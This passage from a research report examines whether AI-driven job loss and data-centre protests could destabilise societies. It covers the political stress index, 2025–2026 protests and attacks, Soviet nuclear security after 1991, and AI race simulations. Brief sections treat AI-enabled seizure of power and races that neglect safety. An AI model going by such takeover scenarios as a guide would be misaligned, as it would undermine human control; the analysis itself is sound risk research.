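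### The political stress index

The studies so far each follow one kind of shock. The political stress index combines several long-running pressures into a single number. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it in his 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* to explain why states collapsed into revolution or civil war. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical societies, later adapted it to the modern United States. The index is a product:

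political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

In Turchin's version, each term is itself a product of simpler quantities.

- Mass mobilisation potential is (1/w) × U × Y, where w is the typical wage divided by economic output per person, U is the share of people living in cities and Y is the share in their twenties.
- Elite mobilisation potential is (1/e) × (E/P), where e is the average income of elites divided by output per person, E is the number of elites and P is the number of positions of power available to them.
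- State fiscal distress is (D/G) × (1 − T), where D is public debt, G is the size of the economy and T is the share of people who trust the state's institutions.

Goldstone and Turchin multiply the terms because they think each pressure makes the others more dangerous. Poor workers without leaders may riot, but a solvent government can usually buy them off or suppress them. Ambitious people who cannot find a position may form factions, but they need followers. A government that has run out of money and trust may still survive if nobody challenges it. The danger is greatest when a struggling government faces both angry crowds and frustrated people able to lead them. The invented figures below show the effect, with each term starting at 1.

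| Invented figures | Mass | Elite | Fiscal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wages fall behind output | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Graduates also outnumber good positions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Debt and distrust also rise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| As above, but the government then halves fiscal distress | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 |

Because the index multiplies the three pressures, raising each by half takes it from 1 to 3.4, rather than the 2.5 it would reach if they were added. The last increase adds more than twice as much to the index as the first, although each is a rise of half. Multiplication can also help a government, because improving any one of the terms reduces the effect of all three.

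AI could plausibly raise mass mobilisation potential, elite mobilisation potential and fiscal distress. If it increased output per person by 30 percent while wages stayed the same, mass mobilisation potential would rise by 30 percent, even though nobody had become poorer. Elite mobilisation potential would rise if AI took over junior professional work while universities kept producing graduates. Fiscal distress would rise if governments that depend on taxing wages lost revenue just as more people needed support.

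Multiplication also magnifies errors. If a researcher overestimates each term by 20 percent, the index comes out 73 percent too high. The elite term is the hardest to measure, because researchers have no agreed count of elites or of the people who hope to join them. Turchin has used substitutes such as the number of lawyers and the size of the largest fortunes, and different substitutes could change the result. The index also has no natural unit, so a value of 3.4 doesn't correspond to a particular number of riots or chance of revolution.

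The theory's record of prediction is also hard to judge. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. Ten years later, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in both. This was a real success, but it was only one forecast, Turchin helped score it, and it was loose enough to fit many outcomes. The American riots of the late 1960s are a problem for the theory because they came after two decades of rising wages and fairly low inequality, when the index was low. Turchin explains them with a separate cycle of about 50 years, which makes the theory harder to prove wrong. Funke and colleagues, using counts of protest across their 20 countries, found peaks in both the 1960s and the early 2010s.

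The index is therefore more useful for explaining which pressures reinforce one another than for forecasting. It also draws attention to frustrated educated people, whom the studies of threshers and factory workers largely leave out.

### Has AI displaced many workers yet?

By late 2026, AI had not caused displacement on the scale of these historical cases. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to appear in the United States (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). They expected hiring and firing to stay low through 2027, and AI to displace more workers in the years after.

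Announcements by employers give a more dramatic impression. In the first ten months of 2026, companies cited AI for 121,401 job cuts, about 20 percent of all announced cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But only 1,265 of them came in October, compared with an average of more than 13,000 a month before that. The total is also small in an economy where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. A company that wants to please investors may also credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

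Layoff counts could also miss displacement, since a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in them. These graduates have no former workmates to organise with and no obvious employer to blame, so their anger might take longer to become political. But in Goldstone and Turchin's theory, they are the kind of frustrated aspirants who contribute to unrest.

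The change could also come suddenly. The Goldman Sachs economists pointed out that in past recessions the number of people in routine jobs fell sharply and did not recover. Employers may learn gradually which jobs AI can do and then cut them all at once when sales fall.

### Whether educated workers would react in the same way

Threshing machines and industrial robots mostly replaced manual workers, but AI can also do the work of programmers, translators and junior lawyers. These workers generally have more savings than a farm labourer had in 1830, and more legal ways to be heard. They vote, they know how to lobby and sue, and some have professional bodies to represent them. They are therefore less likely to break machines and more likely to organise political pressure, though no past case is similar enough for us to be sure.

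Early evidence on voting is mixed. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used survey data from 26 European countries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. It measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the capabilities described in AI patents. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the respondents cannot have been reacting to the systems that now worry office workers.

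*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He grouped most of those in work by what they valued about their jobs. A third valued the work for its own sake, 26 percent mainly valued the pay, 23 percent the company of others and 17 percent the status. Within each group, people who expected AI to replace them were not significantly more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

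Surprisingly, people who expected AI to take their own job had a less negative view of its effect on politics. Many of them did not expect to suffer. Among those who thought AI would replace them and valued work for more than its pay, about half expected AI to improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for pay.

Jacobs found the reverse among people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry. They were much more pessimistic about AI's political effects, and British respondents in this group were more likely to think the system was "rigged". Pessimism rose most steeply among people who valued their work for more than money, and white-collar and high-income workers showed the same divide as everyone else. This fits the older evidence that shared losses have more political effect than private ones. But some of the link may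 arise because the questions about AI were similar, and people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

The survey doesn't contradict the findings on robots, because fear of losing a job may affect votes much less than losing one. Anelli and colleagues estimated people's exposure to a change already under way, while Jacobs asked about a loss that most respondents had not experienced.

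Politicians also influence whether workers connect their troubles with AI and whom they blame. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, using a language model to classify those about AI and work. Among speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect on work, roughly nine in ten from the radical left described it as a threat. Radical-right parties, which gained the most support from exposure to robots, sounded much like mainstream conservatives. More than three-quarters of their speeches described AI as an opportunity and about a third described it as a threat, with some doing both.

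The parties that gained most from earlier displacement had not yet tried to gain from displacement by AI. They could change their position quickly, since AI and work still took up less than 1 percent of parliamentary speech and few voters had a settled view of where each party stood. By November 2026, opponents of AI in the United States had made a target of data centres, which, like threshing machines before them, stand in a particular place and have a known owner.

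### Speed and welfare

The same number of job losses can be manageable or overwhelming depending on how quickly they happen. The number of displaced people out of work at any moment is roughly the number who lose their jobs each year multiplied by the average number of years they take to find another. Suppose, for illustration, that AI eliminates 10 million jobs and each displaced worker takes a year to find a new one. If the losses are spread over 20 years, about 500,000 people are looking for work at any time. If they happen over two years, the figure is 5 million, and the search would probably take longer than a year because so many people would be competing for the same openings.

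The speed of displacement also affects whether workers can organise. Caprettini and Voth contrasted threshing machines, which largely eliminated winter earnings for the largest group of workers in most English counties, with the loss of jobs for telephone operators and secretaries, which happened slowly and affected a small part of the workforce. In a post for the London School of Economics, they argued that large enough losses allow workers to coordinate attacks on the machines and on the local people who profit from them. They recommended welfare provision and alternative employment over slowing down the technology.

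The English evidence partly supports that advice, since machines caused fewer riots where labourers still had common land or a town to go to. Evidence from recent elections is less encouraging. Jacobs cites earlier research finding that generous welfare benefits did not stop workers exposed to automation from turning to populist parties. American districts that lost jobs to Chinese imports also received more government transfers, but their politics still changed.

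One explanation is that benefits replace only part of what people lose. Jacobs expresses this in a simple model of the income a person would need in order to give up a job willingly:

T* = M + (N_w − N_nw) / α

T* is the income needed and M is the person's pay. N_w is the value of everything else the job provides, such as purpose, company and status. N_nw is the value of the purpose, company and status the person could find outside the job, and α converts these values into money. Suppose someone earns £30,000 and would need another £6,000 to make up for the purpose and company they would lose. A benefit equal to their full pay would still leave them £6,000 worse off.

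In the survey, about three-quarters of workers would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income no higher than their current pay, but a fifth would refuse even 120 percent of their pay. The question was about leaving by choice, but someone whose employer has replaced them with a machine may resent it even on full pay.

These findings can be reconciled if riots and votes stem from different losses. A person who cannot feed a family may be willing to burn a barn, and an adequate income removes that motive. Income may do less for a person who feels useless or looked down on, and who can express that feeling by voting, at no personal risk. Welfare might therefore prevent the most violent unrest but leave much of the political anger. No study has tested this directly.

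Governments would also have to find the money to support displaced workers. Colantone, one of the researchers on the robot study, was fairly optimistic about this. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but the firms that install robots are usually successful, so a government can tax their profits to pay for the support. That may be harder with AI if the profits go to a few companies abroad.

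Parliaments have hardly begun to discuss compensation for workers. Chueri and Törnberg found that it made up only 2.3 percent of the responses to AI that speakers proposed, even under a broad definition that included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. Support for adopting and investing in AI made up 55.2 percent, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. If a recession turned gradual automation into sudden job losses, most governments would have to design compensation after the losses had begun.

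## Unrest over AI in 2025 and 2026

AI had not caused large job losses by late 2026, but it had already led to street protests. Most of the protesters opposed data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Nearly all of the protests were peaceful, but there was also sabotage and a few attacks on people in 2025 and 2026.

### How many protests

The best early count of American protests comes from the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) by ACLED, an organisation that records protest and political violence around the world. ACLED found close to 75 demonstrations against data centres in the United States between January and April 2026, more than 40 percent of them in April. In April, these protests were about as numerous as anti-Trump demonstrations, but they made up only about 4 percent of the 789 demonstrations of all kinds.

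On 18 July, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 US states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). HumansFirst, a group co-founded by a former leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement against taxes and big government that emerged in 2009, organised the protests. CoStar, which covers commercial property, put the turnout in the thousands, so the average protest probably drew a few dozen people.

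Small protests like these are easy to miss. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *US Protest Events*, a database run by Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, has crowd sizes for only about 30 percent of its events, mostly the larger ones. Another measure of the opposition is the number of local groups. Data Center Watch, a research firm, found 833 in 49 states, twice as many as before (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in Q1*).

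### Threats

For *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), the Soufan Center, a security research organisation, used automated scraping and manual searches to collect posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. The number of posts jumped in April 2026 and stayed high. Hundreds contained threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence, but they were a small fraction of the opposition. Most direct threats were against buildings and equipment. A small minority were against councillors, planning officials or companies, and many of the rest named no particular place or person.

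These results are rough. The Soufan Center did not publish the total number of posts, so nobody can calculate a rate, and its analysts had to judge which threats were credible. Some users disguise threatening words to get past moderators, which also hides them from a keyword search. The peaks mostly followed viral stories, such as a video in May about drinking water near a Meta data centre in Georgia, so they may reflect how widely a story spread more than how many people had turned against data centres.

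Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, where a contested data centre was under construction, resigned in May, citing death threats. Police in San Francisco responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to records described in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

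### From lawful protest to attacks on people

Lawful protest was by far the most common form of unrest, and it was international. A coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres organised demonstrations across Europe on 6 and 7 November 2026, demanding a pause in construction until the public had decided what it wanted. About 2,000 people marched in Dublin and 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, according to national broadcasters quoted in Bloomberg's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026).

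Civil disobedience, in which people openly break the law to make a political point, was less common. The clearest case came on the first of those two days, when more than 100 people broke into the construction site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. *More Than 100 Protesters Storm a Microsoft Data Center Site in Amsterdam* (Gil, 2026) reports that police arrested at least one of them. The mayor had banned the demonstration, which a campaigner estimated drew about 400 people in total. The protesters said that the site would use as much electricity as all the city's households and delay the building of 30,000 homes. They had occupied it once before, in June. In the United States, police have arrested scores of people for protesting at local meetings or defying the officials in charge.

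Sabotage and vandalism were rarer still, though nobody has a full count. In September 2026, vandals smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and damaged a nearby AI company's building. Police believed about ten people took part. They questioned one woman and released her without conditions (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*).

Europe had more serious cases. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, lists several in *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). Anarchists set fire to a data-centre construction site near Paris in November 2025. In early 2026, an anarchist network called Vulkangruppe attacked Berlin's power supply, cutting off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. In April, anarchist cells attacked a research centre under construction in Pisa and electrical facilities near Bourges in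 France. The attackers often named AI as one of several grievances, along with war, surveillance and fossil fuels. Vulkangruppe was active before the AI boom, and has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011.

Attacks on people were the rarest form of unrest and received the most attention. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but unhurt. On 10 April, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Altman was unhurt. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty.

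Other cases are less clearly about AI. Two days after the firebombing, two people allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that they may not have been targeting him. In June, the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot against a martial-arts event at the White House. The Soufan Center lists the water used by data centres among the plotters' grievances, but the court document described by Abrams (2026) in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* supports only the weaker claim that one suspect had been in contact with a group that held this grievance.

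In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend of AI-related violence. Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, wrote in June that anti-technology violence was accelerating. Two clear attacks on people and a few ambiguous cases are too few to show which view is correct.

### What people object to

Most of the opposition is about local effects. In the Soufan Center's data, the two main complaints were strain on the electricity grid, including higher bills, and the use or pollution of water. Noise, ugly buildings and the compulsory purchase of land came up less often. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Protests have taken place in both Republican and Democratic states.

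The Soufan Center searched for posts about data centres, so its results understate other complaints about AI, most obviously those about jobs. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to a Stanford report quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Writers, illustrators and musicians also complain that companies trained AI on their work without consent or payment. Still, job loss does not seem to have been the main reason for any of the large protests.

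Distrust runs through many of these complaints. In an earlier briefing, The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), analysts found anger at governments and companies that seemed indifferent to AI's effects, and at decisions that users considered undemocratic. Surveys cited by Abrams show how little trust there is to lose:

| Americans who trust... | Share |
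|---|---|
| AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |
| The US government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% |
| The US government to do what is right always or most of the time | 17% |

Fear of human extinction drew far fewer people to the protests, but it appears to have motivated the firebombing of Altman's home. The suspect had predicted that AI would wipe out humanity and carried a document calling for AI executives to be killed. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development. That group and many others critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack.

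Fears of extinction and complaints about water bills may call for different responses. A council can move a data centre or make its owner pay for the grid, but it can do little for someone who expects every new AI model to bring human extinction closer.

### The label "anti-tech extremism"

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat opposition to AI as a possible source of terrorism. In May 2026, according to Gizmodo, WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. In one of the reports, quoted in *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that AI could cause enough chaos within five years to set off large protests, which could turn into "civil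 unrest" and violent extremism, especially in big cities.

This warning is close to the first step in the argument about social disruption, and the police bureau reached it independently. But the warning includes no probability, and a bureau responsible for counterterrorism has reason to focus on the worst case.

A bulletin from Philadelphia's fusion centre shows the problem with acting on such warnings. Its analysts wrote in December 2025 that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres, but said they had no specific information about plans to attack any in the area. They listed disruptive protest, calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" as signs of a growing threat, along with small acts of vandalism. In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026), the civil rights lawyer Paul Hetznecker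 told The Intercept that this cast legitimate and popular concerns as a breeding ground for something sinister. A police spokesman replied that such assessments help agencies understand emerging threats and do not treat lawful speech as a crime.

Even if the police mean no harm to protesters, complaints about bills are a poor warning sign of violence because so many people make them. Suppose that members of all 833 local groups complained about their bills, and that someone near each of two groups later turned violent. Police who treated each group's complaints as a warning would have raised 831 false alarms.

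Abrams recommends looking only for signs of violent intent. The suspect in Altman's case may have given one months earlier, reportedly talking about "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. But the Soufan Center found that most people who used this kind of slang did so without apparently intending to act on it. Looking only for violent intent would therefore still raise many false alarms, but it would leave ordinary protesters alone.

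Critics of the government fear that official suspicion of AI's opponents will spread. In September 2026, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, may have to notify the government. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects the warning to posts in which President Trump blamed opposition to AI on China, though the department did not name any particular protest. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Supporters argue that other essential services now depend on AI. Boguslaw's sources expect the designation to increase surveillance of AI's critics.

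### Would more responsive government reduce violence?

Lubrano uses "anti-technology extremism" more narrowly than the police reports do, to mean the belief that modern technology forms a single system that threatens humanity and must be destroyed. People with this belief attack executives and researchers to set an example for others, and attack infrastructure in the hope that the whole system will collapse. He finds no coordinated international campaign, only small groups and individuals converging on similar targets. He expects the violence to escalate, but notes that no proper database of such attacks exists, which makes it hard to tell a real increase from greater attention to attacks that researchers used to classify as anarchist or environmentalist.

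*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) recommends better data, infrastructure that can survive the loss of any one part, protection for likely victims, and serious engagement with peaceful critics. Lubrano argues that if governments treat those critics as a security threat, they will confirm the extremists' claim that technology serves surveillance and control.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, another scholar of political violence, describes an "accountability gap" that might direct anger at local officials: when an AI system causes harm, it is often unclear who made the decision, so people blame whoever is visible. He also expects attackers to turn to less protected people, such as councillors, as executives improve their security. The shooting at Gibson's home fits the idea that people blame whoever is visible. It is weaker evidence for a shift away from executives, because it happened before the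 attack on Altman and so cannot have been a reaction to any security added after that attack.

Abrams argues that stronger democratic channels would reduce the danger. People may conclude that only violence works if they see that neither companies nor governments respond to them, especially if they believe a catastrophe is near and the democratic process is slow. Abrams therefore favours temporary bans on data centres while states study their effects, and more distance between government and the technology industry.

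The argument is plausible for disputes over water and electricity. Most opponents used the channels open to them, and voters backed restrictions on data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November 2026. But distrust cannot explain much of the violence by itself, since most Americans distrust their government and almost none attack anyone. Local democracy also makes decision-makers easier for angry opponents to reach, and the Soufan Center warns that local elections could bring violence against candidates who support data centres. Researchers could test the argument by comparing threats in New York, which announced a statewide pause on very large data centres in July 2026, with threats in similar states.

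### What the protests imply about larger disruption

The protests show that opponents of AI can organise quickly, across party lines and before many people have lost their jobs. If AI displaced workers on a mass scale, they would find local groups already in place and data centres already a familiar target for protest. It is unknown whether those groups would take up the workers' cause, because people who object to noise from a data centre may have little in common with unemployed programmers.

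The recent growth is a poor basis for forecasting. It covers less than a year, and ACLED expected data-centre protests to increase before the United States election in November 2026, so some of them may fade afterwards. The number of attacks is an even weaker basis. If attacks on people occur independently and at a steady rate, two in a year would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a long-run rate anywhere between one every four years and seven a year. The uncertainty is greater if one attack inspires another.

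It is also unclear how much of the violence AI caused. ACLED describes lone attackers as the main threat to American political figures in general and records three attempts to assassinate President Trump. Some people who attack over AI might otherwise have attacked over another issue.

So far, none of this has seriously strained a government. The largest AI protests required some police, far less than the army needed for the Swing riots. Unrest may affect decisions before it strains a government, and less visibly, through officials who leave office without having been attacked, like the treasurer in Saline Township.

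## How an unsettled society handles dangerous technology worse

Saline Township lost one official, but if AI disrupted a whole country, the effects on its handling of dangerous technology could be much larger. Researchers have suggested five ways this could happen. The government could lose the attention and capacity to oversee the technology. Dangerous materials and knowledge could become less secure. Leaders could take emergency powers, or a faction could seize control. Countries and companies could compete harder and neglect safety. People who distrust the authorities could refuse to cooperate with protective measures.

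### Governments lose attention and capacity

Disruption gives a government urgent work, such as paying benefits, keeping order and rescuing banks. Ministers, experienced officials and money move to that work. Oversight of dangerous technology tends to wait, because neglecting it may cause no visible harm for years. A regulator could then miss a warning, or approve an unsafe AI system because no staff are left to test it.

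Russia in the 1990s came close to this. Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, writes that the Russian government knew how grim conditions had become in its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons facilities. But it had even bigger economic and political problems and felt powerless to help. Thousands of workers went on strike, and some nuclear scientists travelled to Moscow to protest.

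Governments in stable countries neglect such dangers too. Weiner studied four American programmes that tried to find civilian work for former Soviet weapons experts. The United States was stable and rich, and politicians of both parties agreed that the problem was important. Yet the programmes had cost more than $1.2 billion by 2008 and created few permanent jobs. Weiner mainly blames government departments for serving their own interests, but also an unresolved argument in Congress over whether the money was defence or charity. She thinks the programmes would have fallen short even with a larger budget and full Russian cooperation. Some of the neglect that people might blame on turmoil therefore comes from the way governments normally work.

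A crisis may also draw attention to the danger. The Soviet collapse led to the American programmes. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had no time to hold hearings in late 1991, so they attached their plan for securing Soviet weapons to a defence spending bill. Disruption caused by AI could likewise make governments pay more attention to AI, but a government busy with unemployment and data centres may still ignore what the most capable systems can do.

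### Dangerous materials and knowledge become less secure

The Soviet collapse is the best test of whether disorder makes a state lose control of its weapons. It could have led to catastrophe in three steps: the state stops paying the people who guard and understand its weapons, some of those people sell stolen weapons or their expertise, and a buyer uses what they sold.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, there were many nuclear weapons to steal. Allison (2012), in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*, puts the arsenal at 35,000 weapons, spread over thousands of sites. About 22,000 were tactical weapons, designed mainly for the battlefield, and some were small enough to fit in a duffel bag. The newly independent states of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had 3,200 long-range warheads on their soil.

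The state left guards unpaid for months, and some deserted their posts, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Facilities that could not afford electricity lost the use of their alarms and cameras. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of a leading nuclear weapons institute, killed himself, partly out of shame. His staff had gone five months without pay, and their wages, when paid, averaged about $30 a month.

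Some theft followed. In 1993, a naval officer stole four kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. The military investigator said that potatoes were harder to steal. Weapons experts could also sell their knowledge. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in a memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work (Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*). Experts could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a technical university programme in St Petersburg for Iranian students, which the Russian government closed in 1998 on national security grounds.

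*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports on a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12 percent among scientists who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. Grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

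The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Scientists who consider a job may never take it. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the people who worried Western governments most. Scientists who won Western grants may also have already differed from the rest, for example by having more friends abroad. Comparing them with rejected applicants would have been fairer, but the 25 percent figure combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. One of the grant programmes that the survey evaluated also funded it.

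Nunn and Lugar's programme started with $400 million from the American defence budget and grew to about $1 billion a year. It helped pay to remove the long-range warheads from the three new republics and to destroy more than 2,370 missiles. Securing the loose uranium and plutonium went more slowly because of legal restrictions, Russian fears of espionage and American fears of misspent money. According to Allison, the job was only half done after 13 years, and enough material for 44,000 weapons was still vulnerable.

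Even so, no catastrophe followed. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, had warned in December 1991 that even if the Soviets did an excellent job and kept control of 99 percent of 25,000 weapons, they would still lose 250. Twenty years later nobody had found even one outside Russia, so whatever protected the weapons worked far better than that. For an even chance of losing none, each weapon would need less than a 1 in 36,000 chance of going missing, assuming each weapon's fate was independent of the others.

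*Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023) reports that the Soviet collapse led to only minimal losses of nuclear material and a limited leak of expertise. Siegfried Hecker ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time and worked closely with its Russian counterparts. In CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, he gives most of the credit to the professionalism and patriotism of Russian nuclear workers, who often went six months without pay. Allison agrees and adds political reasons. The American and Russian governments both wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power to emerge from the collapse. The Russian military could still carry 14,000 tactical warheads home by truck, train and aircraft. Moscow kept the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine. Ukraine gave up the missiles in return for reactor fuel, aid and assurances about its borders, which Russia broke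 twenty years later. American research contracts also kept some institutes running through the worst years.

Hecker and Allison both took part in the rescue, so they have reason to think well of it. A theft could also have gone undetected. But Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, also found that few weapons scientists had sold secrets, although many desperately needed money. Tens of thousands had instead left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

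The Soviet case supports the claim that disorder weakens security, but not that catastrophe follows. It may also be a poor guide to AI. An inventory can reveal that a warhead has been stolen, whereas a thief can copy an AI model's files and leave the originals in place. On the other hand, AI researchers are unlikely to go unpaid during a disruption that makes their employers rich. Biologists, engineers and security staff whose work AI had taken over would be more likely to struggle financially, but their countries would probably still have working governments.

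### Leaders take emergency powers or seize control

Disorder gives leaders a reason to rule by decree, and frightened people may let them. Courts, legislatures and the press then have less power to stop a reckless decision. Or a faction may use the disorder to take over. If the new rulers controlled superhuman AI, they might be impossible to remove. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, since it could destroy humanity's long-term potential without killing everyone.

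The early steps have happened before. In February 1933 the German government used a fire at the parliament building to suspend civil liberties, and within a month Hitler had the power to make laws without parliament. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet security establishment put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and surrounded the Kremlin with tanks, but their coup collapsed within days. These are famous cases, so they don't show how often emergencies lead to dictatorship. Many governments have taken emergency powers during wars and epidemics and later given them up.

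The last step, from taking power to keeping it forever, is the least certain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. AI could remove this limit by running surveillance and weapons in their place. A coup would therefore be more dangerous later in the transition, when the new rulers could enforce their orders with machines instead of soldiers.

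Kulveit and colleagues also count the threat of protest and revolution among the things that keep governments responsive, so reducing unrest could make governments less responsive. A state that used AI to predict and stop every protest would be calmer, but its citizens would have lost one of their last means of resisting it.

### Rivals compete harder and neglect safety

A government in economic trouble may see faster AI development as a way out, or fear that a rival will take advantage of its weakness. If it speeds up, its rivals may do the same, and each then has less time to test its systems.

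In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government could also strike early for fear that its rival would soon gain a decisive lead. But Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might promote peace by creating wealth and helping to monitor arms agreements, and they did not think China was yet set on racing to superintelligence.

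Research on whether trouble at home leads to war has produced mixed results. Stephen Walt argued in *Revolution and War* (1996) that revolutions make war more likely because the new government and its neighbours each see the other as both threatening and easy to defeat. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran the year after Iran's 1979 revolution. Jeff Colgan found in *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013) that leaders who came to power through a revolution were more likely than others to start international conflicts.

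The idea that leaders start wars to distract the public from problems at home has less support. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, during an economic crisis. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Taylor Fravel re-examined that invasion and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found little evidence that domestic unrest drove either decision. In an earlier study of China's border disputes, Fravel found that its leaders were more willing to compromise when they faced threats to their rule at home, because they wanted their neighbours' help. AI is more likely to cause strikes and lost elections than a revolution, and such disruption could make a government either more aggressive or more cautious.

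Simulation games give some idea of what happens once a race has started. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies usually raced. They assured governments that they cared about safety, but often gave it low priority in private. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Governments made policy slowly and usually in reaction to events, which tended to make matters worse. Players almost never reached a good outcome without coordinating, which usually required a government to intervene. Deception was common even after players had signed an agreement.

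These findings come from the memories of the three people who ran most of the games, not from a count of what players did. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it can't show how likely a race is. Players may also be more willing to attack than real leaders, because their attacks don't kill anyone. Nobody compared games where the players' countries were calm with games where they were in turmoil. The games make it plausible that racing leads people to neglect safety, but the claim that disruption leads to racing rests on the research about war, which has mixed results.

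### Distrust undermines protective measures

Some dangers can be contained only if millions of people cooperate. In an epidemic, people have to stay home when ill, report their contacts and accept vaccines, and they may refuse if they distrust those asking. AI could increase that distrust by putting people out of work or filling the news with fakes.

The best evidence comes from COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for factors outside governments' control. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections and, where vaccines were widely available, higher vaccination rates. The same was true of countries with less corruption. Official pandemic preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infections. According to IHME's *Lack of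 trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), neither did democracy, income inequality, universal health care or hospital capacity.

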